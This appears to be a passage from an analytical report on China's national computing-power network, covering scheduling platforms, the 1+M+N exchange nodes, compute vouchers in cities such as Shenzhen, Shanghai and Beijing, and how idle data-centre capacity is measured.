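The capacity counted for a machine depends on the numerical precision assumed. A newer Huawei machine with 1,024 Ascend 950 chips delivers 1 EFLOPS at FP8 or 2 EFLOPS at FP4, according to 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*.

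| Chip | Precision assumed for the total | Chips needed for 2,185 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | FP16 | 2.8 million |
| Nvidia H100 | FP16 | 2.2 million |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | FP8 | 2.2 million |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | FP4 | 1.1 million |

China's actual stock includes many older, slower chips, so the number of chips is probably higher than the FP16 rows suggest.

The national total is not comparable with the speeds in supercomputer rankings. The best-known ranking, the Top500, lists machines by how fast they solve a large set of equations at FP64, whereas the Chinese method uses chips' rated speeds at FP16. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reached about 1.7 EFLOPS in the Top500 test when it took first place in November 2024. It has about 44,000 chips, each rated at nearly 1 PFLOPS at FP16, so the Chinese method would count it as about 43 EFLOPS. By that method, the national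 total equals about 50 El Capitans. Dividing the total by El Capitan's Top500 speed would wrongly give more than 1,200. Even the figure of 50 is generous to China, because El Capitan's chips can all work on one problem, while China's are spread over many sites with different owners.

### One format for unlike machines

A national platform needs data centres to describe their machines in the same way, whether they use Huawei or Nvidia chips. TC609, a national committee on data standards, has published nine technical documents for the network. Zhang Xianghong, who heads its working group on data infrastructure, told Wang and Wu that these largely establish the framework, though the committee will keep revising them. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告(2026 年)* (2026) lists among the key technologies standard identifiers for compute resources and a common interface through which customers can rent different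 kinds of chip.

Ningxia is testing two further standards for the national platform, one for measuring compute in several dimensions and one for measuring how efficiently it is used. The first could fix the problem with Xiamen's form if it requires data centres to report a separate speed for each precision.

Companies are also inventing their own units. Fang Lei, chairman of the cloud company 九章云极, told China Securities Journal (2026) that his company sells compute by the "degree", or 312 TFLOPS for one hour. The name comes from the everyday Chinese word for a kilowatt-hour, and the number matches the FP16 rating of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

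Compute is harder to standardise than electricity. A kilowatt-hour can power any appliance, whereas a program written for Nvidia's chips usually needs changes before it will run on Huawei's. A common format lets officials display the combined capacity of both kinds of chip, but engineers still cannot use them interchangeably.

### Seeing a chip and controlling it

If the network exists to reduce waste, monitoring can help officials find idle machines, refuse a new data centre in a city with plenty of spare capacity, and check whether a company used the compute it rented. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, said monitoring would help China move away from simply building more, according to People's Daily.

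The same records would help a government that wanted to concentrate compute. Officials could see which data centres hold the most chips of one model, which of those chips are Nvidia's, and who is renting them. However, Xiamen's form omits the speed of the connections between servers, which the planner of a large training run would need to know. A thousand identical chips on the form could be one training cluster or 125 separate servers with eight chips each. The form collects much more information about customers and contracts, which suits supervising a rental market better than preparing for a crash programme. However, one city's form is weak evidence of national intentions.

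Monitoring does not give officials control of the chips. In Xiamen, the data centre sends its report and the city's platform returns a confirmation. Neither the daily report nor the contract submission lets the city stop one job and start another. The data centre's operator controls the software that does this, and a customer has usually paid for the time. To switch jobs, someone would have to save the customer's work, clear the machines and adapt the new user's program to the chips.

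The government could order a state-owned carrier to do all this. That power comes from ownership and law, and it predates the platforms. With monitoring, officials would know which data centres to call. When MIIT announced nationwide monitoring in September 2026, it still listed integrated scheduling as a next step. The NDA had begun to connect monitoring with scheduling in August, when more than 20 organisations that schedule compute joined its trial platform.

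## How a job is sent to a distant data centre

Suppose a manufacturer in Shanghai has 10 terabytes (TB) of product photographs and wants to use them to train an image model to spot defects in its products. Its engineers need 64 Huawei chips for about 100 hours. They want the finished model within five days and can spend up to 80,000 yuan. Scheduling platforms exist for customers like this one.

A platform could find the company a data centre with idle chips in, say, Guizhou, about 1,500 kilometres away. The company would send its photographs and program there, and the data centre would run the job and send back the finished model.

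### Finding a site

Before anyone can rent a chip through a platform, its owner has to list it. MIIT's construction plan for interconnection nodes (2026) sets out the procedure. A node is a provincial or industry exchange for compute. The data centre registers with the node and receives a unique code, which the node files with a national register. The data centre then connects its systems to the node through a standard interface. Under MIIT's 2025 action plan, the code describes the machines' owner, industry, location, type and specification. Cloud companies and telecoms carriers that want to resell other owners' compute have to register separately.

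The manufacturer then submits its request. The node searches one database of machines and another of network lines, and returns the specifications that fit. MIIT calls this step "interconnected scheduling", but it is mostly a search. The procedure has no step in which the node orders a data centre to take the job.

Zhang Huawei of China Mobile told Wang and Wu that a job's urgency, budget and chip requirements should determine where it runs. MIIT's plan has no formula for weighing these factors, but computer scientists have worked on the problem for years. The survey *Task Scheduling in Geo-Distributed Computing* (2025) cites methods that take account of energy, network traffic and how long a job can wait. *Electricity Cost Minimization for Multi-Workflow Allocation in Geo-Distributed Data Centers* (2025) aims to minimise electricity cost while meeting each deadline, with transfer times that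 depend on the bandwidth between data centres. The model in *Optimal Energy and LLM Task Scheduling for Multiple Cloud Data Centers* (2026) instead maximises the operator's profit, and allows a remote site only if the data can arrive before the job starts.

A simplified rule for a customer, based on these models, is to choose the site $s$ with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_s \; \underbrace{p_s\, n\, R_s}_{\text{compute}} + \underbrace{q_s\, D}_{\text{transfer}} + \underbrace{w\, T_s}_{\text{delay}}$$

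where the time until the job is finished is

$$T_s = \max\left(\frac{D}{B_s},\, Q_s\right) + R_s$$

Here $p_s$ is the price of one chip for one hour, $n$ the number of chips and $R_s$ the running time. $D$ is the amount of data, $q_s$ the price of moving each terabyte and $B_s$ the speed of the line. $Q_s$ is the wait until $n$ chips are free, and $w$ is what an hour of delay costs the customer. The data can travel while the job is in the queue, so only the longer of the transfer time and the queue time adds to the delay.

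A site qualifies only if it meets three conditions:

$$\text{chip type}_s = \text{chip type requested}, \qquad T_s \le \text{deadline}, \qquad p_s\, n\, R_s + q_s\, D \le \text{budget}$$

This example of the manufacturer's choice uses invented but plausible prices. An hour of delay costs the manufacturer 200 yuan, and both sites have 64 Huawei chips free now.

| | Shanghai | Guizhou, 1 Gbit/s line | Guizhou, 10 Gbit/s line |
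|---|---|---|---|
| Price per chip-hour | 12 yuan | 8 yuan | 8 yuan |
| Compute | 76,800 yuan | 51,200 yuan | 51,200 yuan |
| Transfer | 0 | 1,000 yuan | 3,000 yuan |
| Time to finish | 100 hours | 122 hours | 102 hours |
| Cost of delay | 20,000 yuan | 24,400 yuan | 20,400 yuan |
| Total | 96,800 yuan | 76,600 yuan | 74,600 yuan |
| Meets the five-day deadline | yes | no | yes |

Guizhou is the best choice, but only with the faster line, because the job would finish two hours late on the slower one. A site in Gansu that charged 6 yuan for Nvidia chips would not qualify, because the company asked for Huawei's.

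The rule sends the whole job to one site. If Guizhou had 40 suitable chips free and Gansu had 24, the manufacturer would have to wait or look elsewhere.

### Which jobs can travel

Ten terabytes is 80 trillion bits. Sending them over a line that carries 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 10 Gbit/s, the transfer takes about 2.2 hours.

Actual transfers take longer because the sender has to wait for the other end to confirm what has arrived, and common transfer methods slow down sharply when data is lost on the way. Both problems get worse with distance. MIIT's action plan therefore promotes new transfer protocols, and Gansu has worked with Purple Mountain Laboratories, a research institute in Nanjing, on a network with very steady delays. Gansu Daily (2026) reported that the network lost no data over 10,000 kilometres, with delays varying by less than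 50 millionths of a second.

The manufacturer's own connection is much slower than the long-distance cables, which are not usually the slowest part of the route. A faster connection costs money. By September 2026 China had more than 70 transmission corridors between computing hubs and other important regions, according to Xinhua. Guizhou's lines to other provinces can carry more than 60,000 Gbit/s in total, according to the provincial broadcaster, Guizhou Television (2026), which is enough capacity to move the manufacturer's photographs in under two seconds.

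Whether a job can be sent to a distant data centre depends mainly on how much computing it needs per terabyte of data. Training a large language model from scratch is a good candidate. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words) takes up about 60 TB at four bytes per token, so a 10 Gbit/s line could deliver it in about 13 hours, while the training run lasts weeks. Film rendering can also tolerate delay. Zhang Xianghong, who works on the network's standards, compared both jobs to delivery trucks that stay in the ordinary lanes of a motorway while remote surgery uses the emergency lane.

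Small requests can also be sent to a distant data centre without a noticeable delay. A 500-megabyte CT scan takes four seconds to upload at 1 Gbit/s, so the radiologist won't notice the extra 10 milliseconds that distance adds. A question to a chatbot is only a few kilobytes, and the model usually takes much longer to write its answer than the question takes to cross the country.

The worst candidates for a distant data centre are jobs that involve a lot of data but need little computing. A city with a petabyte (1,000 TB) of traffic video would need more than nine days to send it at 10 Gbit/s. If the analysis took one day, the city should use nearby machines.

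MIIT's targets for moving data are modest. Its *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025), a list of technologies that it wanted companies to develop by 2026, includes a target of moving a total of 10 petabytes from at least four eastern regions into western storage. A single 10 Gbit/s line could carry that much in about three months. The ministry also asked for software that uses the hours when networks are quiet.

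### Running the job and paying for it

The company also has to send its software. Engineers usually pack a program into a "container", which bundles it with the supporting code it needs to start on an unfamiliar machine. The site's operator then assigns the chips. China Mobile's Hubei branch can make resources available within minutes through its scheduling platform, Yunshu, according to 财讯网's promotional account, *湖北移动“灵伴算网”亮相2026 MWC 上海，打造运营商级算网融合服务新范式* (2026).

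During a long run, the program regularly saves its progress. If a machine fails, the engineers can restart from the last saved copy, and in its 2025 list MIIT asked for systems that do this within minutes. The engineers could also restart the run at another site with the same kind of chip, after moving the saved copy and the training data there.

Sellers commonly charge by the card-hour, which is the use of one AI card for one hour. The manufacturer would use 6,400 card-hours. If it rented through a reseller, it would pay the reseller, which would pay the data centre. A local government might cover part of the bill with a compute voucher. MIIT's action plan called for common rules on measuring, pricing and trading compute, and on how a data centre leaves the system.

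Some operators prefer to charge by the token, so customers pay for a model's output instead of renting chips. A group led by China Southern Power Grid, one of the country's two main grid companies, plans to use tokens as the unit on an exchange for the electricity industry. The exchange is to cover everything from dispatch to settlement by 2027, according to *国家算力互联互通“1+M+N”行业节点培育名单公布* (朱 and 李, 2026).

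### Who runs the platforms

The largest marketplace is on MIIT's China Computing Power Platform. According to Xinhua, its business users, who number at least 10,000, can choose from over 2,000 computing products and over 300 large AI models. Xinhua gave no figures for sales or jobs.

MIIT is also building a system of exchanges called "1+M+N", for one national node, M regional nodes and N industry nodes. The national node issues the codes and monitors the system. On 28 August 2026 MIIT published the list of 17 provinces that will build regional nodes, and National Business Daily (2026) warned against confusing them with the eight hubs. Hubs are designated places to build data centres, while nodes connect existing ones. Eleven of the 17 provinces belong to a hub. The other six are Shanxi, Liaoning, Heilongjiang, Fujian, Hubei and Shaanxi. Three hub provinces, Tianjin, Jiangsu and Anhui, are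 not on the list.

MIIT received 245 bids for the industry nodes, from groups that included more than 400 companies in total, and chose 38. The electricity exchange is one of the 38. Another, for film and television production, went to a company in Hunan province, according to Rednet (2026), a local news site.

Companies run the commercial side of the regional nodes. In Gansu, they are the local branches of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. In Guizhou, the three carriers share the work with the provincial grid company, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026). The province's communications administration, which regulates telecoms, maintains the register of codes and the monitoring system.

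MIIT wants to connect most of the country's "public" compute in a standard way by 2028. "Public" seems to mean capacity that owners offer to outside customers, so chips that a company keeps for its own models would not count towards the target. MIIT explained in China Electronics News (2025) that connected compute is compute that others can query, communicate with and call on, so that data and programs can move between sites. MIIT could meet the target without joining two sites for one job. The plan separately mentions training on mixed groups of chips, but that is a different technical problem from connecting marketplaces.

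In June 2025 Chen Yili, the deputy chief engineer of CAICT, which advises MIIT, told a conference that "everything will be handed over to our cloud" for organisation and scheduling, according to Reuters. The system MIIT approved a year later is less centralised, with 17 regional and 38 industry exchanges under different operators. CAICT and the three carriers have also been building a trial network since May 2025. It links the carriers' own machines with those of other owners around the country, according to China News Service (2025).

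The NDA has its own trial platform. According to Guizhou Television, the scheduling organisations that joined it in August 2026 included the cloud businesses of China Mobile and China Telecom, the Guizhou Big Data Group and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. Shanghai has a platform of each kind, and in 2026 its data bureau and communications administration used a single notice to invite companies to join both.

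Researchers also have the national supercomputing internet, which links supercomputing centres such as the one in Xi'an. The network's core node opened in July 2026, according to National Business Daily. MIIT's action plan calls for the supercomputing internet, Pengcheng Laboratory's China Computing Net and the platforms that cities and companies run to adopt the common standards. For now, a customer who wants to search all the compute on offer has to look in several places.

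### What the provinces have connected

Provincial reports contain many figures for capacity but very little about use. The table converts their figures to EFLOPS. The figures may not all be based on the same numerical precision, and some include general computing as well as AI.

| Province or region | Total capacity | Capacity on a scheduling platform | Published activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubei | 18 | 2.9 (China Mobile's Lingban) | no job count |
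| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | not given | not given | no job count |
| Gansu | 215 | not given | no job count |
| Guizhou | 176 | over 10,000 AI cards (Suanjia) | over 40 million card-hours |
| Hunan | over 15 | 10.7 connected, 3.5 available for dispatch | 980 registered users |

Lingban is a commercial service that China Mobile's Hubei branch launched in May 2026. It draws on 27 data centres and 42 smaller computing nodes, some still under construction, and also takes in idle machines from other owners. China Mobile advertises a delay of 10 milliseconds between Wuhan and each of the eight hubs. This figure is plausible because no hub is much more than 1,200 kilometres from Wuhan in a straight line.

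Hubei also has a separate platform for its regional node. The company behind it has agreements in principle with Jiangxi, Hunan and Henan provinces and has signed cooperation agreements with six of the eight hubs, according to Hubei Daily (2026). The newspaper also reported that, as of October 2026, central authorities had not yet issued operating rules for the nodes.

Lü Xiaochen, who runs an AI computing centre in a mountainous county of Hubei, is among those hoping for business from the node. He told the newspaper that customers had been hard to find and that he expected the node to make the centre more visible. A marketplace can help a centre like his find customers.

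The busiest location in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region is Langfang, a city in Hebei about an hour's drive from Beijing. Its data centres serve Huawei and the online retailer JD.com, among others, according to Xinhua. Officials opened Hebei's regional node on 12 September 2026 and launched a scheduling platform for Langfang at the same event. Beijing has its own node, so even this closely linked region doesn't have a single exchange.

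Gansu has the largest capacity in the table, at nearly 10 per cent of the national total. Its data centre zone, Qingyang, has paired with more than 50 cities that might send it work. Gansu Daily did not report how much work these cities had sent.

Guizhou provides the best evidence of actual use. Its computing industry earned 82.4 billion yuan from services in 2025, and more than 90 per cent of its users were outside the province, according to Guizhou Television. Customers in China therefore send plenty of work to distant data centres. But the province is a base for Huawei's cloud business and other large companies, which can sell directly to their customers. The broadcaster did not say how much of the revenue came through scheduling platforms.

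Suanjia, a private company in Guizhou that connects 11 computing centres around the country, does publish how much computing it supplies. The total had passed 40 million card-hours by August 2026, according to Tianyan News (2026). That equals about 4,600 cards running continuously for a year, or about five and a half times the 7.2 million card-hours in a 30-day training run on 10,000 chips. But Suanjia's total is spread over several years and many customers. It has served nearly 60,000 developers and 150 businesses, according to Guizhou Television. Its revenue in 2025 was about 47 million yuan, less than a thousandth of what the province's computing industry earned.

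The 98 deals on the platform of the data centre zone near Hohhot averaged about 1.3 million yuan each. At that size, they too look more like negotiated rental contracts than small jobs that software sends automatically to the cheapest site.

MIIT and the NDA have announced how much capacity they monitor and how many organisations have joined, but not how many jobs are sent between provinces. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the national platforms move a large share of China's AI work or almost none. Suanjia's revenue and the Hohhot deals suggest that the share is small.

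### Can a platform make a data centre take a job?

On the evidence so far, a platform has no such power over another company's machines. Shanghai's 2026 notice invited data centres to apply as "partners". Joining was voluntary, but those that joined had to promise to connect their machines, report data and provide a stable service, normally for at least a year.

NDRC spokesperson Li Chao likewise said in June 2026 that market forces would play a decisive role in the network, while the commission would coordinate and give guidance, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026).

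An owner such as China Mobile can send a job to any of its own sites without asking another company. China Mobile has 73.8 EFLOPS across the country, including training centres of 10,000 cards each in Hohhot and Harbin, according to a promotional article on Xinhua's website (2026). But this capacity is only about 3 per cent of MIIT's national total for June. A platform could control much more than that only if several large owners cooperated or the government ordered them to.

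### Why a free chip may be no use

The hardest obstacle to remove is that chips from different makers need different software. Programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's collection of tools and ready-made routines, for its chips. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is called CANN. Many AI programs are written in a general framework that can work with either, but developers often add routines for one chip to make a program faster. Someone must rewrite and test those routines before the program will run well on the other. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* concluded that the two can't form a single seamless cloud, and that MIIT might have to let customers choose their hardware. That would help data centres with Nvidia chips fill their capacity but might do little for those with Huawei's.

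Chen Yili of CAICT disagreed, telling the 2025 conference that users "do not need to worry about what chips are at the bottom layer" because they would only have to specify how much computing and network capacity they needed.

Chen's description fits inference, where customers use a finished model, much better than training. If a company pays for answers from DeepSeek, the operator can prepare one version of the model for Nvidia's chips and another for Huawei's, and send each request to whichever chips are free. China Mobile already offers more than 300 models through one service, and its platform supports chips from at least four Chinese makers. But the manufacturer in Shanghai has its own training program, and its engineers need to know which kind of chip they are renting unless they have prepared the program for both.

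In 2025 MIIT set companies a research target of building, by 2026, a system that could manage at least five computing centres with different kinds of chips and run three types of job on them. A system covering the whole country would have to manage far more centres. Chen said at the time that the ministry had licensed at least 7,000.

Delay rules out fewer jobs than the publicity about it suggests. China Mobile advertises delays of 1 millisecond within a city, 5 within a province and 20 across the country, and several provinces promote similar "latency circles". But for the manufacturer's 100-hour job, the speed of its connection and the length of the queue matter far more.

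Some owners don't want their data to leave the premises. When China Mobile's Hubei branch built a flood-forecasting system with a university and the commission that manages the Yangtze, the data had to stay on site. Such a customer can use a distant data centre only for the parts of a job that don't need the protected data. Others may worry about who is responsible for a leak, since a single job can involve a platform, a reseller, a network operator and a data centre. In its action plan, MIIT tells these parties to define their responsibilities more clearly and promotes techniques for computing on data without revealing it.

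Owners also have little reason to offer their best machines. Listing chips on a platform can help a data centre sell idle capacity, but a fully booked centre gains nothing from it. Hunan's figures are consistent with this. Its platform had connected 23 computing centres by the end of November 2026, according to Rednet, but only a third of their capacity was available for dispatch. The rest may already have been in use, or the owners may have held it back.

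Customers with small jobs can do well in such a market, but those who want thousands of chips will struggle. Even if all of Hunan's 3.5 EFLOPS of dispatchable capacity were suitable for AI, it would equal only about 4,500 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The manufacturer might easily find 64 chips there, but a laboratory that needed 10,000 could not find them on the whole platform.

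## How compute vouchers work and whom they reach

A compute voucher (算力券) is a local government's promise to pay part of the bill when a firm, university or laboratory rents computing power. The government sets a budget and publishes its rules. The user signs a contract with a data centre or cloud company, applies for the voucher and runs its job, and the government pays its share after receiving proof that the job ran. A voucher makes compute cheaper but doesn't add any chips, and the user still has to find a supplier. Charlie Chai of the research group 86Research said that vouchers would help with cost but not with scarcity, according to OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*.

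Chengdu, in the south-west, announced the first vouchers in January 2023, according to a commentary on 环球网. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) says the NDRC encouraged vouchers in its December 2023 guidance for East Data West Computing. PYMNTS's *China Offers ‘Computing Vouchers’ to Small AI Startups*, citing the Financial Times, reported that at least 17 cities had promised them. Local budgets supply most of the money, so the terms vary widely.

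### A voucher in Shenzhen

Shenzhen calls its version a "training voucher" (训力券). The city's science and technology innovation bureau, 深圳市科技创新局 (2025), opened a round of applications in October 2025. To qualify, an organisation in Shenzhen had to spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on renting AI compute. The voucher covered up to 50 per cent of the contract, or 60 per cent for a company less than a year old, with a limit of 10 million yuan per user per year. For an annual bill of $C$ yuan, the largest possible voucher $V$ was therefore

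$$V = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } C < 500{,}000 \\ \min(rC,\; 10{,}000{,}000) & \text{if } C \ge 500{,}000 \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is 0.5, or 0.6 for a new company. For a company that has existed for three years, this gives:

| Annual compute bill | Largest voucher | User pays |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 yuan | 0 | 400,000 yuan |
| 1.2 million yuan | 600,000 yuan | 600,000 yuan |
| 20 million yuan | 10 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
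| 100 million yuan | 10 million yuan | 90 million yuan |

If the firm with the 1.2 million yuan bill were six months old, it could get 720,000 yuan and pay the remaining 480,000. Either firm might get less, because the city's research budget limits the total.

Applying takes a lot of paperwork for a small company. An established firm needs an audited annual report, a tax certificate, and proof of qualifications for the project leader and two colleagues, and it cannot hire an agent to handle the application. The bureau has 60 working days to decide.

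The firm pays its own share to the supplier, which collects the rest from the city after finishing the work. Until the city pays, the supplier covers up to half of the bill, or more if the customer is a new company. Under the bureau's 2026 guide to redeeming vouchers, the supplier submits invoices, bank records, and evidence of the computing and its results. A supplier can claim only once per contract, and unused vouchers expire.

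Suppliers also have to get onto the city's list. The bureau's rules require them to have a company or branch in Shenzhen, a telecoms licence, software that logs usage, and at least 300 PFLOPS of computing power at FP16. A single 384-chip Huawei Atlas 900 A3 would meet the computing requirement. The vouchers pay for training and for test runs that check a model's progress, but not for running a finished model for customers.

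Shenzhen has made the scheme more useful to firms that spend heavily on computing power. In the bureau's 2024 guide, the limit was 3 million yuan for small and medium-sized firms and 2 million for larger ones. Only new companies seeking the 60 per cent rate had to spend at least 500,000 yuan. A year later, that minimum applied to all applicants, and the limit was 10 million yuan for firms of any size.

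### How the schemes compare

The table compares Shenzhen's scheme with five others. The details for Chengdu come from OpenGov Asia's *Revolutionising AI and High-Performance Computing* (2023), and those for Henan province, Yuzhong district in Chongqing, Shanghai and Beijing come from government documents. The figure for Shenzhen's budget comes from News Minimalist's *Chinese cities launch subsidies to enhance access to AI computing power*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report.

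| Place and year | Budget (yuan) | Share of bill | Cap per user (yuan) | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu, 2023 | 10 million a year | not given | not given | two named centres in Chengdu |
| Henan, 2023 | 50 million a year | 20% | 1 million a year | the Zhengzhou supercomputing centre, or other centres above a minimum size |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 600 million | up to 30%; up to 100% for one year with district money | none stated | supplier with no ties to the user |
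| Shenzhen, 2025 | 500 million a year | up to 50% or 60% | 10 million a year | listed supplier; bill of at least 500,000 yuan |
| Yuzhong, 2025 | not given | not given | 1 million | recognised public platform; amount depends on revenue, investment and jobs |
| Beijing, 2026 | not given | up to 10–50% | 300,000 to 30 million | four kinds of project; supplier with no ties to the user |

Shanghai also offers 300 million yuan in "model vouchers", which help firms buy access to finished AI models, and 100 million yuan in vouchers for training data. Together with the compute vouchers, these come to 1 billion yuan, which is probably the sum that GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026) attributes to compute vouchers alone.

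Money in Beijing goes largely to big projects. A research institute working on robots, scientific AI or similar subjects can get up to 30 million yuan, while a company that has newly registered an AI model can get at most 300,000. The city's 2025 rules were stricter, requiring a project to train a large model to have a compute bill of at least 80 million yuan. Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the city, has its own vouchers, which pay 30 per cent of the rent for AI chips, up to 20 million yuan a year per firm. The voucher budget is 100 million yuan a year, so five firms receiving the maximum would use all of it.

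Even these sums are small compared with the cost of a large training run. At 12 yuan per card-hour, the price assumed for Shanghai in the manufacturer's example, a 30-day run on 10,000 chips would cost about 86 million yuan. Shenzhen's largest voucher would cover less than an eighth of that, and Beijing's about a third. The Foreign Policy Research Institute concluded that vouchers typically suit small specialised models and are not meant to fund training large general-purpose ones. This is right for most cities, but Beijing's largest vouchers could substantially help a serious laboratory.

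The Shanghai manufacturer's bill of 51,200 to 76,800 yuan would be far too small for Shenzhen's scheme. The coastal city of Quanzhou has a lower threshold. Under its government's 2026 rules, if a firm spends more than 50,000 yuan a year on AI cloud services, the city covers 30 per cent of the bill, up to 100,000 yuan per firm. If the manufacturer were in Quanzhou and its rental counted as such a service, it would get between about 15,000 and 23,000 yuan.

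Shenzhen's and Shanghai's application rules do not require Chinese chips. The sample forms in Shanghai's 2026 call for applications include Nvidia's A100 and H100 as well as Huawei's Ascend 910B. Beijing refuses to subsidise equipment that national authorities have called insecure or advised against using, but it does not name the equipment.

Governments promote Chinese chips more directly through subsidies to data centres. E-Town pays up to 10 per cent of the price of servers with Chinese AI chips, according to 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2025年国产算力底座专项奖励办事指南* (2025). To qualify, the owner must offer the servers on the zone's scheduling platform and serve at least five firms. In November 2025 China began offering electricity subsidies of up to 50 per cent to data centres that use Chinese chips, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*.

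### Computing supermarkets and computing banks

In April 2026, MIIT announced a national campaign to make compute cheaper and easier to use for small and medium-sized firms. The ministry aims for the campaign to reach at least 10 of the 15 main industry categories for such firms by the end of 2028 (Cheng, 2026, *China explores 'token banks' for SMEs*). It plans to distribute vouchers through existing service platforms for small firms, and it encouraged local authorities to simplify the paperwork. It also wants suppliers to let customers pay by usage, including by the token.

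The ministry's ideas include a "computing supermarket", an online marketplace much like the existing scheduling platforms, and a "computing bank", where a firm can deposit idle capacity and withdraw capacity later. The brokerage GF Securities expects such banks to earn money by managing deposits and shifting work to quieter hours, according to 环球网's *上海提出对企业开展AI研发应用,给予“算力券”“模型券”等支持* (2026).

Say a design firm has 100 AI cards that it does not need in January. It lets the bank's other customers use them for 10,000 card-hours, in return for 10,000 card-hours on someone else's machines in June. The bank only records that it owes the firm those hours. It can't store the computing itself, since an hour in which a chip stands idle is lost. If all its customers are busy in June, the bank can't provide the hours, and if the only free cards are a different make, the firm may not be able to use them.

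Vouchers lower the cost of compute, but they don't address another reason why small firms rent little of it. Pan Helin, who sits on an MIIT expert committee, said small firms had limited enthusiasm for adopting AI, partly because they did not know what it could do for their business, according to Global Times' *MIIT launches plan to boost computing power for SMEs, drive intelligent transformation*.

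### New customers, or the same ones in another city

Suppose a firm in Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, spends 2 million yuan a year on compute. If a voucher persuades it to start another AI project, China's data centres get more work. If the firm moves to Shanghai for the voucher and runs the same jobs there, Shanghai gains a customer but national demand for compute stays the same. If it stays in Suzhou and collects a voucher for work it would have done anyway, the voucher only replaces some of the firm's own spending with public money.

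Cities advertise their voucher budgets widely, but redemption totals are much harder to find, and even those would not separate these three effects. The best evidence comes from a May 2026 investigation by *Outlook*, Xinhua's weekly magazine, which found that many cities were using vouchers to attract AI companies from elsewhere. A software company in Jiangsu province had set up a joint company in Shanghai because the city offered subsidies and helped it find a computing partner. One official worried that some firms were opening local branches just to collect the money.

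Other cities had joined in because they were afraid of falling behind. One manufacturing city in the Yangtze Delta, with little local demand for compute, copied its neighbours' vouchers and could not give them all away. Vouchers may not have been what companies wanted most. A chip-design software company that moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai told *Outlook* that it valued Shanghai's industry and the chance to test its products there more than the compute policy.

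Some subsidies also come too late to influence the decision to rent. In 2026, Beijing accepted claims for compute that suppliers had delivered between September 2025 and March 2026. Companies that expected the scheme to continue might have rented more because of it, but for the others the money only refunded compute they had already rented.

Vouchers that work only at local data centres can undermine the national network. In the earlier example, the Shanghai manufacturer's total cost was 96,800 yuan at home and 74,600 in Guizhou over the fast line. If the city paid 30 per cent of the compute bill, but only at local sites, the cost in Shanghai would fall to 73,760 yuan and the job would stay there. The city would spend 23,040 yuan, and the manufacturer would save 840 compared with going to Guizhou. Shanghai's actual rules do not include this restriction, but Chengdu tied its vouchers to two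 centres in the city. The Strategist also found that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offered better terms than poorer western places, which draws business away from the regions where planners want more of it.

A company could commit fraud by renting from its own subsidiary at an inflated price and collecting half the bill from the city, so Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen require that the user and supplier have no ties. Beijing also requires a market price, and E-Town sends in outside auditors. Shanghai asks firms for a record of every job, and its assessors can check any entry against the computer's logs. In the city's sample record, a firm has rented 128 cards for 90 days and used 88 per cent of the time it paid for. *Outlook* reported concerns about abuse but no proven case of voucher fraud. However, an official said that some subsidised AI companies had collapsed or disappeared, leaving few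 assets for the government to recover.

### Spreading compute around or keeping it in reserve

The vouchers fit the view that the national computing network exists mainly to find users for idle machines. Most schemes limit what each user can receive, which spreads the money among many organisations with separate projects. Yuzhong's document describes its subsidy as a way to "absorb" (消纳) computing resources, a word Chinese officials also use for finding buyers for surplus wind and solar power. Some data centre operators in Zhengzhou were desperate enough to give away vouchers themselves, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, which cited MIT Technology Review.

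But vouchers are too small to fill the country's data centres. At the full 30 per cent rate, Shanghai's 600 million yuan of vouchers would support 2 billion yuan of rentals. At 12 yuan per card-hour, that would rent about 19,000 cards for a year, while China has the equivalent of roughly 2.8 million Ascend 910Cs.

If the state is preparing for one concentrated programme, vouchers could help preserve capacity for it. They bring in customers for data centres that might otherwise close, and some schemes require the compute to be on a public platform. The zone in Zhengzhou, for instance, subsidises only compute bought through its own scheduling platform, according to the city's evening newspaper, 郑州晚报 (2024). Shanghai's job records would also show officials the size of each model and the amount of training data, which Xiamen's monitoring form leaves out.

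However, the support for data centres is too weak to sustain this argument. The head of a local state-owned company told *Outlook* that the government's subsidies went to users, not to the company, whose data centre could cover its running costs but not depreciation on its equipment. Such a centre can stay open for now but will struggle to replace its chips when they become outdated. Vouchers also do little to preserve the large training clusters that a concentrated programme would need most, since a supplier in Shenzhen can qualify with a single Huawei machine.

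The application rules in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen contain no clause giving the government priority access to subsidised chips in an emergency. A clause like that would be much better evidence of such a plan.

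## Whether idle data centres are being filled

Compute vouchers and scheduling platforms are both based on the assumption that China has many idle AI chips, but estimates of how many vary enormously. One widely repeated figure is that up to 80 per cent of new capacity is unused, while Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that almost no card in his company's cloud was idle. Both could be true, because they describe different machines and different kinds of idleness.

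### Three rates for one data centre

Zheng Zheng of a Shanghai network company told a conference in November 2026 that operators should track three rates, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. The rack-up rate is the share of capacity an operator has installed. The allocation rate is the share it has assigned to customers, and the effective utilization rate is the share doing productive work. Zheng wanted effective utilization to be the final test.

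Take a data centre with room for 10,000 chips. The owner has installed 9,000, customers have booked 5,400 of those, and the booked chips work half the time. On average, 2,700 chips are working:

$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.27$$

The owner could correctly report 90 per cent to the city government, the sales manager 60 per cent to the board, and an auditor 27 per cent.

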